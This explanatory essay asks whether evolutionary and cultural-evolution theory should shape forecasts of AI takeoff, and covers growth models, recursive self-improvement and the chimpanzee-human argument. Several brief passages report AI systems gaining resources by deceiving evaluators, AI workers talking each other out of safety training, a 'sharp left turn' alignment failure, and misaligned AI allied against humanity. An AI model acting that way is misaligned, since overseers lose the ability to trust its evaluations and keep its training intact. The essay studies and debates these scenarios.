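# Should evolutionary theory and models of cultural evolution inform predictions of AI progress?

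## What is a takeoff forecast, and what is cultural evolution?

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will match people at most intellectual work, and how fast the systems will improve after that. Forecasters mostly use trends in computing power, test results, surveys of researchers, and models in which AI speeds up AI research. Evolutionary theory describes populations whose members vary and copy themselves at different rates, and anthropologists have extended it to human skills, beliefs and technologies. People disagree about whether forecasters should use it. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 essay in Scientific American, argued that machines able to upgrade their own designs would follow the same evolutionary laws as bacteria, animals and plants. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from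 AIs?* that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The two claims are compatible because the first concerns how self-upgrading machines would behave and the second concerns what a single historical episode can prove, so whether the theory is useful depends largely on what a forecaster wants it for.

### Takeoff

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Forecasters use a separate term, timeline, for the date when human-level AI arrives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a timeline at Davos in January 2026 when he predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. That prediction does not cover how fast models would improve afterward, although the mechanism Amodei has described, a loop in which systems good at coding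 and research produce the next generation of models, could continue past the Nobel level.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, gives two definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the clock time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls decades to centuries slow, months to years moderate, and minutes to days fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures economic output, and calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas the world economy now grows at around 3 percent and takes more than twenty years to double. A three-year takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition and could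 well be slow by Christiano's. If capabilities rose rapidly inside a laboratory before anyone deployed the result, a takeoff could also be fast by Bostrom's definition before it affected economic output.

A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. A continuous takeoff follows the trend extrapolated from past progress, and a discontinuous one rises far above it. If a capability has doubled every four months for years and continues to do so, it grows eightfold in a year without any break in the trend. Advanced AI could also arrive early and then improve gradually, as Sarma and colleagues observe of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario with a very short timeline. The distinction matters because people who appeal to human evolution usually do so to argue for a discontinuity, which a forecast of rapid progress doesn't require.

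Most forecasts of a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train their more capable successors. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes three ways this could happen. AI systems can write better code and designs for the next generation, from training algorithms to chips; they can improve the data that models learn from; or many systems can specialise and divide the labour. The paper matches all three to the evolutionary processes usually thought to have raised human intelligence.

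*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology since the dawn of humanity. The paper defines two narrower conditions. Progress shows self-sustaining acceleration if AI systems are enough to keep it speeding up while human labour, computing power for training and other outside inputs stay constant. An intelligence explosion, in the paper's strict sense, means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This describes the behaviour of an equation, since no physical system could literally do it. Most writers use "intelligence explosion" for any takeoff in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate. Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee either of the paper's conditions, because an automated laboratory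 may still slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the one before.

### Darwinian processes and fitness

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: the members of a population vary, they pass their traits on to their offspring, and those traits affect how much they reproduce. Change under these conditions is a Darwinian process, whatever the population consists of. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains to a general audience that evolution doesn't require DNA, cells, or life.

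Suppose, for example, that two versions of a chain letter are circulating, with a hundred copies of each. Version A promises good luck to those who forward it, and its recipients post two copies on average. Version B promises nothing, and its recipients post 1.2. After five rounds there are 3,200 copies of A and about 250 of B, and A has gone from half of the population to 93 percent of it without anyone intending this. The result needs all three conditions. If every letter had the same wording, there would be no differences to select among. If people rewrote the letters from memory so badly that the new ones did not resemble the old, A's advantage would disappear at each round. And if the wording did not affect how often people forwarded a letter, the shares would still change by chance, which biologists call drift, but in no particular direction.

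A variant's fitness is the expected rate at which it reproduces, here 2 for A and 1.2 for B. The average fitness of the letters starts at 1.6 and rises to 1.7 after one round, because A now makes up a larger share. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proved a general theorem to this effect in 1930. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives a version in which average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness, which for the letters is 0.16 divided by 1.6, or 0.1. The theorem holds only if copying introduces no changes. With enough miscopying, average fitness can fall.

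Letter A will take over even if it is false and badly written, because this arithmetic doesn't take quality into account. Harris, a neuroscientist, defines the fitness of an AI program as the amount of computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants. A program could get those resources through real ability or by deceiving its evaluators, and in his model, selection favours both if both add to fitness. A forecaster who reads "fitness will rise" as "AI will get better" is therefore assuming that whoever allocates the resources can tell good systems from bad ones.

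Software can already meet the three conditions. In Tierra, a computer simulation, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry lists parasites, parasites of parasites, and arms races among the things such systems have produced over many generations. But Tierra's programs run in a sandbox, and it is much harder to tell whether commercial AI development resembles their evolution.

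### Cultural evolution

Cultural evolution is change over time in socially learned information. In *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, the anthropologists Bentley and O'Brien (2012) count knowledge, beliefs and skills as culture if people acquire them from one another, for instance by teaching or imitation, and if they can affect what people do. Theorists model cultural transmission as a Darwinian process in which ways of doing things vary and learners retain some and drop others. They also allow for invention, diffusion and drift.

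Cultural evolution only partly resembles genetic evolution. A child receives its genes once, from two parents, but can learn from neighbours, rivals and books throughout its life. Mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, whereas a potter who changes a glaze usually has a goal. The potter's apprentices can then copy the improved glaze, but what the potter learned does not enter the potter's genes. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call this inheritance of acquired improvements Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and treat it as a mechanism separate from natural selection.

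Culture also changes faster than genes. Bentley and O'Brien note that innovations tend to spread more quickly than mutations because people can learn them without waiting for a new generation to be born. Pope calculates that a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation. Even if only one part in ten thousand of what each generation learns enters the shared stock of knowledge, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. This calculation treats one update in one brain as roughly equivalent to one generation of selection across a species, which is hard to defend or even to test. The figure therefore deserves little weight, though hardly anyone disputes that culture evolves faster than genes.

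Many animals learn from each other, but human culture is unusual because it accumulates. Each generation starts from what the last one did, modifies it a little and passes it on, so improvements are kept and later ones build on them. Researchers call this the ratchet effect. They call the result cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that has grown over generations beyond what any one person could invent.

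For example, cooks in Mesoamerica have for thousands of years boiled and soaked maize in water with lime or wood ash. The alkali lets the body absorb the grain's niacin, a vitamin. People who live mainly on untreated maize can develop pellagra, a sometimes fatal disease. The cooks who established the practice knew nothing about niacin, and chemists identified its role in pellagra only in the 1930s. Europeans who adopted the crop without the treatment suffered from pellagra for generations. A practice can spread for one reason and be valuable for another. Health may not be what kept this one going, because lime also loosens the hulls and makes a dough that holds together, which a cook notices the same day.

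In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) describe a population as a collective brain, a network of people that stores, combines and improves ideas, and can therefore hold knowledge that none of its members could have worked out. They argue that most inventions recombine elements already in circulation, and cite as evidence the many ideas and inventions that several people came up with independently, such as calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. They expect the same person to look more creative in a larger network. In the models they draw on, innovation depends on how many people there are, how well connected they are, how they transmit what they know and how differently they think. They also argue that the 56 billion neurons the human lineage added over about two million years were used for learning from others and teaching them, rather than for solving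 problems alone.

Henrich and Muthukrishna present this as a correction to the common view in cognitive science that human success comes from the reasoning power of individual brains. Multiple invention partly supports them, because it shows that no particular genius was indispensable. But someone still had to put the pieces together, and multiple invention doesn't show how much ability that took. For AI, if individual brainpower explains human success, a machine with more of it should have a large advantage even on its own. If the network explains it, a forecaster should also ask how many AI systems there are, what they can learn from one another, and how much human knowledge they can draw on.

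### Four uses of evolution in a forecast

Writers use evolution in AI forecasts as an analogy, a reference class, a model, or a literal description of what AI systems do. They often switch between these uses without saying so.

The best-known analogy is that humans went from being one ape among several to dominating the planet in a short stretch of evolutionary time, so AI might rise as abruptly. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) draws a broader parallel. It argues that complexity can grow exponentially in evolution because new processes build on earlier ones, and that AI that improves itself would accelerate in the same way. Such analogies are useful only to the extent that the two cases share causes. Pope's calculation is relevant because, if human progress took off when the results of fast learning within lifetimes began to accumulate as culture, the human case is evidence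 about AI only if AI development has a comparable change ahead of it.

Using evolution as a reference class means collecting past events of the same kind and asking how often they happened, how long they took and how large they were. Bentley and O'Brien propose three tipping points (thresholds at which a small disturbance changes a system qualitatively and permanently): language, the storage of information outside the brain, and technology that accumulates and manipulates information outside humans. They say that, like climate modellers, they depend on the past for data, and they warn that the long, slow stretches of human prehistory can mislead us about what is coming. Biologists have a longer list, the major transitions in evolution, which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry defined in 1995 chiefly as shifts in how organisms store and transmit information. Critics say that the original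 eight don't belong together, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. For example, the step from primate to human societies did not merge free-living individuals into a larger organism, as the step to complex cells did. With so few cases, some of them disputed, the class can't support a precise estimate.

Other writers use the mathematics of evolutionary theory. Lo and Zhao compare how many generations a population needs to adapt to a changed environment under natural selection alone, with inherited learning added, and with agents that also generate and test variants of themselves. Harris replaces random mutation with programs that design their successors. Such a model makes its assumptions explicit, so a reader can check whether the conclusion follows. But it measures time in generations. To predict a date, a forecaster also has to know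 how long a generation of AI systems lasts and whether that length is changing, and evolutionary theory doesn't provide either.

The literal claim is that AI systems themselves evolve, or soon will. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, call AI systems "evolvable" if their components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think such systems may soon emerge from current trends. If they are right, evolutionary theory applies to AI directly, whether or not AI resembles apes, and would mainly help predict which traits spread. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they ask anyone who speculates about the timescale to do so with "restrained confidence".

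An objection to one of these uses may not apply to the others. For example, engineers work towards goals, unlike mutation. This weakens the analogy with the human rise, because a directed search and a blind one may speed up at quite different points. It is no objection to Harris's model or to Lo and Zhao's, which already include directed improvement. It is unclear how much it weakens the literal claim. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich compare present AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeding meets Lewontin's three conditions just as wild selection does, so on their view AI may count as evolving without giving us reason to expect the selfishness that evolution in the wild has so often produced.

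## Do takeoff forecasts leave evolution out?

Formal takeoff models come mostly from growth economics. They track how good AI software is and how much effort goes into improving it, usually treating each as a single number. A single number can summarise a population well enough for a forecast, as a birth rate does. The models don't include variants that reproduce and compete, so people who think technology evolves will suspect that something is missing, but some of what they are looking for is already in the models under another name.

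### The growth equation

The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies to AI. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it takes to train a system of a given ability. If A doubles, the same ability costs half as much computing. Let R be research effort and g the growth rate of A. Then

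g = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.5, it multiplies the rate by only 1.41, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same results. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvement becomes as researchers use up the easier ideas. At β = 0.5, software that is four times better improves at half the rate for the same effort.

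With human researchers, R does not depend on A. If R stops growing, g falls as A rises, so steady progress requires ever more researchers. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research and that R rises in proportion to A. Then g is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

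Small differences in the exponents matter a great deal. If λ−β is 0.2, a tenfold rise in A multiplies g by 1.58. If it is −0.2, the same rise multiplies g by 0.63. Suppose that software efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research. With the positive exponent, the next three tenfold improvements take about 1.7, 1.1 and 0.7 years, and A reaches infinity in roughly four and a half years. With the negative exponent, they take 2.7, 4.2 and 6.7 years. The two paths would be hard to tell apart at first, because after one year the software would be 3.5 times better with the positive exponent and 2.7 times better with the negative one, and published estimates of the present rate already range from 3 to 10 times a year.

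Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff rely on the same substitution. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considers AI companies that run thousands or millions of copies of a system as good as a top human scientist. He thinks only "double digits" of top human researchers may be driving the biggest innovations today. If 50 such people became a million copies, R would rise 20,000-fold. Progress would be about 140 times faster at λ = 0.5 but only about 20 times faster at λ = 0.3, even if there were always enough computing power for experiments. In 2026 Davidson and three co-authors extended the model to several technologies that improve one another.

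The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes the loop with a "progress multiplier", the factor by which AI speeds up research. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* points out that the scenario assumes very strong coding agents will mature into research agents that understand experiments better. In the equation, this means R has to keep rising with A after AI has taken over the programming.

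### How strong the loop is now

Better software makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort, but either link could be weak, so R need not rise in proportion to A. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore multiplies λ/β by the strength of the two links, and progress accelerates on its own if the product exceeds 1. The paper puts λ/β at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale the research group Epoch AI built from many tests, and finds that tripling software efficiency adds about seven points.

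With those values, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Seven points would then roughly triple the effort, as in the proportional case. To estimate how close AI companies are to this threshold, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that its AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, so the feedback loop is a little under 60 percent as strong as it must be for progress to sustain itself.

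The paper regards the fourfold figure as very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a survey by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would make the increase about 4 percent a point and halve the estimated strength of the loop. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the paper's calibration, a gap that wide would correspond to a productivity gain of only 1.3 to 1.6 times. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how much AI helps researchers, which nobody has measured well. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

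An average over 16 points may also understate how strong the loop is now, since a gain in ability that made little difference to researchers in 2025 could help them a lot today. Late in 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been improving on certain tasks about twice as fast as in previous years, and that increased use of AI in research could account for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that means four-fifths of the added speed, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a wide range for the speed-up, about 1.3 to 3 times, and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence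 explosion?* points out that METR also used Anthropic's own capability index and unpublished data. Outsiders therefore cannot check the result.

METR's finding counts against one of Naam's September arguments, that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. It does not establish that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic did not hold its computing power, staff and other outside inputs constant, although METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, find that progress has accelerated while each unit of progress has become more expensive. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

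A real acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total computing power needed still falls only by about half, because the other process needs as much as before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such temporary accelerations growth spurts and argues that they are likely, because AI will probably help most where people can easily check results.

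### The charge and who makes it

An evolutionary critic can object that takeoff models omit four things. The models follow one leading system or one industry-wide total, although many variants compete. They include no environment that favours some variants over others. They do not describe how ideas pass between laboratories or between AI systems. They also do not account for society noticing what is happening and changing its behaviour.

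Few people have criticized takeoff models for leaving out evolution, and some who seem to do so are discussing how AI systems will behave. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that debates on AI safety and existential risk have paid too little attention to evolvable AI. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry finds it strange that the debate on catastrophic risk neglects natural selection. He argues that selection is proven to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, whereas the more popular argument, that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to preserve itself, rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are related. Because both complaints are about behavior, they could be right even if the growth equation predicted every date correctly.

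Sarma and colleagues find that forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and they recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex-systems researchers. They also want independent teams to challenge the core assumptions of influential takeoff models. They do not mention evolutionary theorists, though their recommendation would leave room for them.

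The most direct objections to a takeoff forecast on such grounds are in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The researcher accepts most of the forecast, including its short timeline, and never appeals to evolutionary theory. But he objects that the scenario merges the leading American laboratories into one fictional company, OpenBrain, and he expects ideas to keep leaking between the real laboratories.

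### Evolution in earlier forecasts

Forecasters can reply that they have used evolution for years. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines used six biological quantities, called anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train AI that transforms the world. One of them, the evolution anchor, treats the whole history of animals up to modern humans as a single search for human intelligence and estimates that the search took about 10^41 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Cotra gave this anchor 10 percent of the weight in her forecast.

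Another of her anchors, the computation in one human lifetime, is about 10^24 operations. The largest training runs had reached roughly that level by the end of 2021, and the evolution anchor is 10^17 times higher. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and at that pace the gap would close in the late 2040s, or sooner with better software. Many forecasters treat the evolution anchor as an upper bound, because natural selection worked without foresight and was not directed at intelligence, whereas engineers are trying to produce it.

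One problem with an upper bound of this kind is that our existence is only weak evidence that blind search finds intelligence easily. Even if it almost never did, anyone doing the calculation would be on one of the few planets where it had. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued that this objection has less force against abilities that evolved several times. Complex learning and memory arose in separate lineages, which is harder to put down to luck.

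The reply is correct that Cotra used evolution in a quantitative forecast, but she used it to estimate how much computing human-level AI might require. The anchor gives a timeline but cannot be used to infer how fast AI would improve afterwards, and it includes none of the four things the critic says are missing. Pope denies that we can learn anything about the rate of AI development from human evolution, so he could accept this criticism of takeoff models no more easily than he could accept the anchor.

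The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws a distinction that helps separate the different uses. The outer algorithm is the process that searches for an intelligent design, and the inner algorithm is the design itself. For humans, the outer algorithm is natural selection and the inner one is whatever the brain does. For AI, the outer algorithm is people trying out architectures and training methods. A later version of the scheme adds a third level, effects, for comparing only outcomes, such as how suddenly humans outstripped other apes.

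Cotra's evolution anchor mainly concerns the outer level, since it adds up the computation used in a search. Comparisons between neuron counts and the size of AI models concern the inner level, and they are rough at best, since an African elephant has about 250 billion neurons and a human has 86 billion. Recursive self-improvement involves both levels, because the product of the search takes over the searching. Human brains did not redesign human brains, so natural selection offers no close precedent for the point when R starts to depend on A. Variation, selection and transmission also belong to the outer level, where the critic has to show that a single number for research effort leaves out something that would change the result.

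### Variants and shared ideas

The exponent λ already provides part of the answer, since a value below 1 allows for the fact that when many researchers pursue the same idea, most of their effort adds nothing. But forecasters estimate λ/β from a period in which people did nearly all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing for experiments into one measure of effort, and assumes that all of it acts on the existing stock of software in the same way. This assumption lets the paper use the record of human research to predict what AI researchers will achieve.

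A million copies of one model might differ from one another much less than a million people do. If they tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, doubling their number adds less than doubling a human workforce would. If β is 0.5, for example, fully automated research accelerates when λ is 0.6 but slows down if the similarity of the copies lowers λ to 0.4. A lack of variation could therefore change the forecast from an explosion to diminishing growth without any other change to the growth model.

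Competition between companies might not supply the missing variety. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), the AI researcher Abram Demski argued that even hundreds or thousands of leading companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. MIRI's essay raises the related problem that the computing needed to integrate AI workers' output may grow exponentially as their number increases. According to Noahpinion, Naam has also argued that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. None of these sources measures λ for AI researchers. An experiment that doubled the number of agents on a research problem while holding their computing for experiments constant would be more useful for estimating it than an analogy with biology.

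Transmission between laboratories also matters because it can keep rivals close to the leader. MIRI's author describes "slipstream effects", by which a trailing laboratory benefits from the leader's work. Researchers change employers or talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal unpublished ones. He expects rivals to stay less than two months behind the leader in early 2027, while *AI 2027* predicts that the gaps will widen as the best systems help to build better ones. He also doubts that a company could hide its progress for long, because it has to release models to attract talent and investors.

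Suppose five equal laboratories work in complete isolation. If they shared everything, the effort behind each advance would rise fivefold, and at λ = 0.5 progress would be 2.2 times as fast. An industry-wide estimate needs no separate term for the transmission of ideas, provided ideas keep spreading between laboratories as much as they did when the data were collected. A scenario about one secretive company does need one, because the company and its rivals no longer benefit from each other's discoveries. Leaving transmission out therefore has little effect on the expected date for the industry, but it could greatly change the predicted lead of a single laboratory.

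AI systems may also spread unwanted ideas to one another. The same essay imagines groups of AI workers trying to talk each other out of their safety training, in a rebellion that perpetuates itself. It lists these "cancerous memes" among the bottlenecks that could delay progress. Their spread is closer to a Darwinian process than anything in the growth equation, but the essay doesn't estimate how long the delay would be.

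### What does the selecting

Growth models include a crude form of market selection. Better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for chips and data, and these produce better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes such loops and shows that they can strengthen the feedback loop from software research, or even sustain an acceleration by themselves. The argument applies both to the whole economy and to a single firm. If investors move money from a weaker laboratory to a stronger one, these models represent the effect as a change in the growth of computing power, so a forecaster can include it without tracking each laboratory.

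The models are less informative about what the market selects for. According to the paper, laboratories finance most of their spending from outside investment rather than sales, so their budgets depend largely on what investors expect. If investors respond mainly to test scores, money will go to systems that do well on tests, whether or not those systems are useful.

The paper separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the research loop to continue, so an AI company's software progress could accelerate while its systems made little difference to the rest of the economy. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes an industry that has moved from pursuing general intelligence towards coding and AI research, on the theory that general superintelligence will follow soon after AI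 automates the research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Progress in narrow capabilities may still spill over into broad ones. A system built to optimise test results might discover a way of learning from very few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere. Evolutionary theory is a reminder to ask what the environment rewards, but forecasters have to study AI systems to find out how large the spillover is.

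### A society that responds

People can slow the loop by withholding its inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. A model that extrapolates the growth of computing power from past trends will not reflect such resistance until it appears in the data. The effect could be large, because less computing power means smaller training runs, fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers.

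Forecasters disagree about how much the rest of society will hold AI back. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the view that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict "speed limits" apply to its progress. People could also respond by using AI to protect themselves, and a scenario can go wrong if it gives the new powers only to attackers.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this objection in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). In the pessimistic ending of *AI 2027*, an AI that its makers have failed to align with human interests kills everyone. Buterin points out that even this ending includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that a world with such medicine should also be able to defend itself against engineered diseases. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by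 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors. He concludes that a biological attack would be far less certain to succeed than in the scenario.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack if a friendly AI and a capable company were there to organise it, but he doubted that they would be. He expected power to have become concentrated by then, and thought defenders six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months. He also conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, which *AI 2027* kept simple. Demski added that if the best AI systems were all allied against humanity, they could fail to produce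 the defences that mattered.

Davidson replied that an attacker would need years to build physical infrastructure, so defenders six months behind could still have time. Both positions depend on how fast AI is improving. A six-month lead means 2.8 times the capability if capability doubles every four months, and 64 times if it doubles every month. Buterin's objection would therefore change the predicted outcome of a takeoff more than its date, and it is stronger if the takeoff is slow.

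## Does the rise of humans show that AI progress will jump?

The lineages of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, yet only one of the two species has been to the Moon. People who expect AI capabilities to jump often argue from this contrast. Most versions of the argument have four premises:

1. Humans and chimpanzees diverged recently, so evolution had time to make only limited changes.
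2. Their brains differ modestly. Ours are larger but have the same main parts.
3. Their powers differ enormously.
4. Whatever turned a modest difference in brains into an enormous difference in power applies to minds in general, including artificial ones.

If all four are true, a small improvement in AI could at some point make it vastly more capable. The dispute is mostly about the fourth.

### Where the argument comes from

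Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, developed the argument in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In his dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, the character Believer points out that brains have grown steadily larger. Believer infers from the hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) that once a brain is large and complex enough, further improvements bring even greater benefits. Another character, Skeptic, replies that sexual selection could explain the growth.

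Yudkowsky (2013) gave a fuller version of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He thinks most of the human advantage comes from better cognitive algorithms, meaning the way the brain processes information, rather than from brain size. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, had been enough to make a human, he argues, humans would have evolved much sooner. His main evidence is that natural selection kept producing improvements, with no sign that each one took ten times as long as the last. Natural selection is a blind and inefficient search, and it worked in much the same way throughout. If a mind could do the searching instead, each improvement would also speed up the search. Yudkowsky concludes that such a mind would either stall early or improve explosively, with only a narrow range in between.

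In terms of the growth equation, Yudkowsky uses hominid history to argue that β is small, so that better minds do not become much harder to find. The record is weak evidence for this. It shows that the benefits of larger brains outweighed their drawbacks, but not how much smarter they made their owners. Those benefits may also have persisted for a reason that has little to do with brain design. If early humans were building up a stock of skills, as Henrich and Muthukrishna think, a bigger brain became more valuable because there was more to learn. An AI system redesigning itself would get the same benefit only if it also had a growing stock of knowledge to draw on. Yudkowsky was aware of part of this problem. His outline of the paper, *New report*, lists a section on how much of the human advantage came from smarter individuals and how much from a one-time gain.

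In 2022 Nate Soares, also of MIRI, named a related prediction the "sharp left turn". Soares, as quoted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), expects some team to build an AI that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most skilled feats, just as humans can engineer rockets without having been selected for it. He expects the AI's alignment to fail at the same time, much as humans, who had evolved to reproduce, invented condoms. It is possible to expect the jump in ability without the failure of alignment.

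### What natural selection rewarded

In reply to the chimpanzee argument, Christiano says that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or accumulate technology, so he would not be surprised if simple changes could make them much better at both. Even among humans, individuals gained little from passing on knowledge that mainly helped the group. Once natural selection began to favor these abilities, they could improve very fast, because evolution had not yet made the easy improvements. Technologies can also leap in features that nobody has been working on. For example, mobile phones became passable torches quite suddenly, when manufacturers added a light for the camera. But AI developers are always trying to make useful systems, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements as they go and usefulness to rise smoothly.

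In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) split this reply into two claims and gave each a rough probability. He gave 50 percent to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30 percent to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

Ngo doubts the first claim because culture might not have been worth much to a chimpanzee. He cites experiments by Lewis and Laland, which suggest that the value of culture rises steeply with the accuracy of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, it takes 1/(1−p) attempts on average before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 attempts at 90 percent accuracy, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Culture could therefore become valuable quite abruptly to a species whose memory and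 attention improved at a steady rate, even if selection had favoured cultural skills all along. Ngo put a 40 percent probability on this kind of explanation for why other animals lack advanced culture. He put 45 percent on Christiano's explanation, that selection didn't directly favour it, and 15 percent on the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for animals with less general ability.

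Christiano's explanation has some support from the fact that a speaker needs a listener, and each has reason to distrust the other. But chimpanzees and other animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar problems, perhaps because it began among relatives. Language could have started among relatives too.

In the discussion under his essay, Ngo imagined someone breeding monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that had made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect these monkeys to develop one much more smoothly than humans did. Ngo leaned slightly towards a path about as abrupt as ours. If Ngo is right, the abruptness comes from the nature of intelligence, and developers who aim at usefulness from the start could still see abrupt progress.

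Ngo also doubts that developers will find every easy improvement. For example, researchers dismissed the potential of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the networks' limitations. An idea overlooked for years may have a larger effect when someone tries it, because far more computing power is available by then. Developers also cannot train a system directly on usefulness. They train it on something they can measure and hope that the skills generalise, as they did with GPT-3. A system's useful abilities may therefore be by-products, as humans' were.

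A commenter calculated that if the two claims are independent, Ngo's probabilities imply a 15 percent chance (0.5 × 0.3) that both are true, and so an 85 percent chance that Christiano's reply fails. Ngo had nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He explained that he was rebutting a rebuttal of one piece of support for the original argument, and that a debate so deep in the details ignores most of what is relevant.

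Another commenter made a better point in Christiano's favour. Even clumsy developers would see fairly continuous progress if they kept judging their systems by usefulness, because continuity depends on what developers select for, not on how skilled they are. An AI system with serious gaps can also still earn money because people can do the parts it can't, whereas an animal has to manage everything itself. These points are more reassuring about the economy than about a laboratory, because a company could find an overlooked idea and see its internal systems improve abruptly before any customer had used them.

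### From genes to culture

Another objection to the fourth premise is that the gain in intelligence was not what mattered. Berglund (2020), in *Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI*, argues that humans went from the savanna to advanced civilisation because the mechanism of improvement changed. Genes had been accumulating improvements slowly, and then culture took over, passing knowledge accurately from one generation to the next. On this view, the analogy holds for AI only if AI goes through a comparable change of mechanism. Berglund suggests this could be an AI repeatedly improving its own source code, or many AI systems coordinating very fast.

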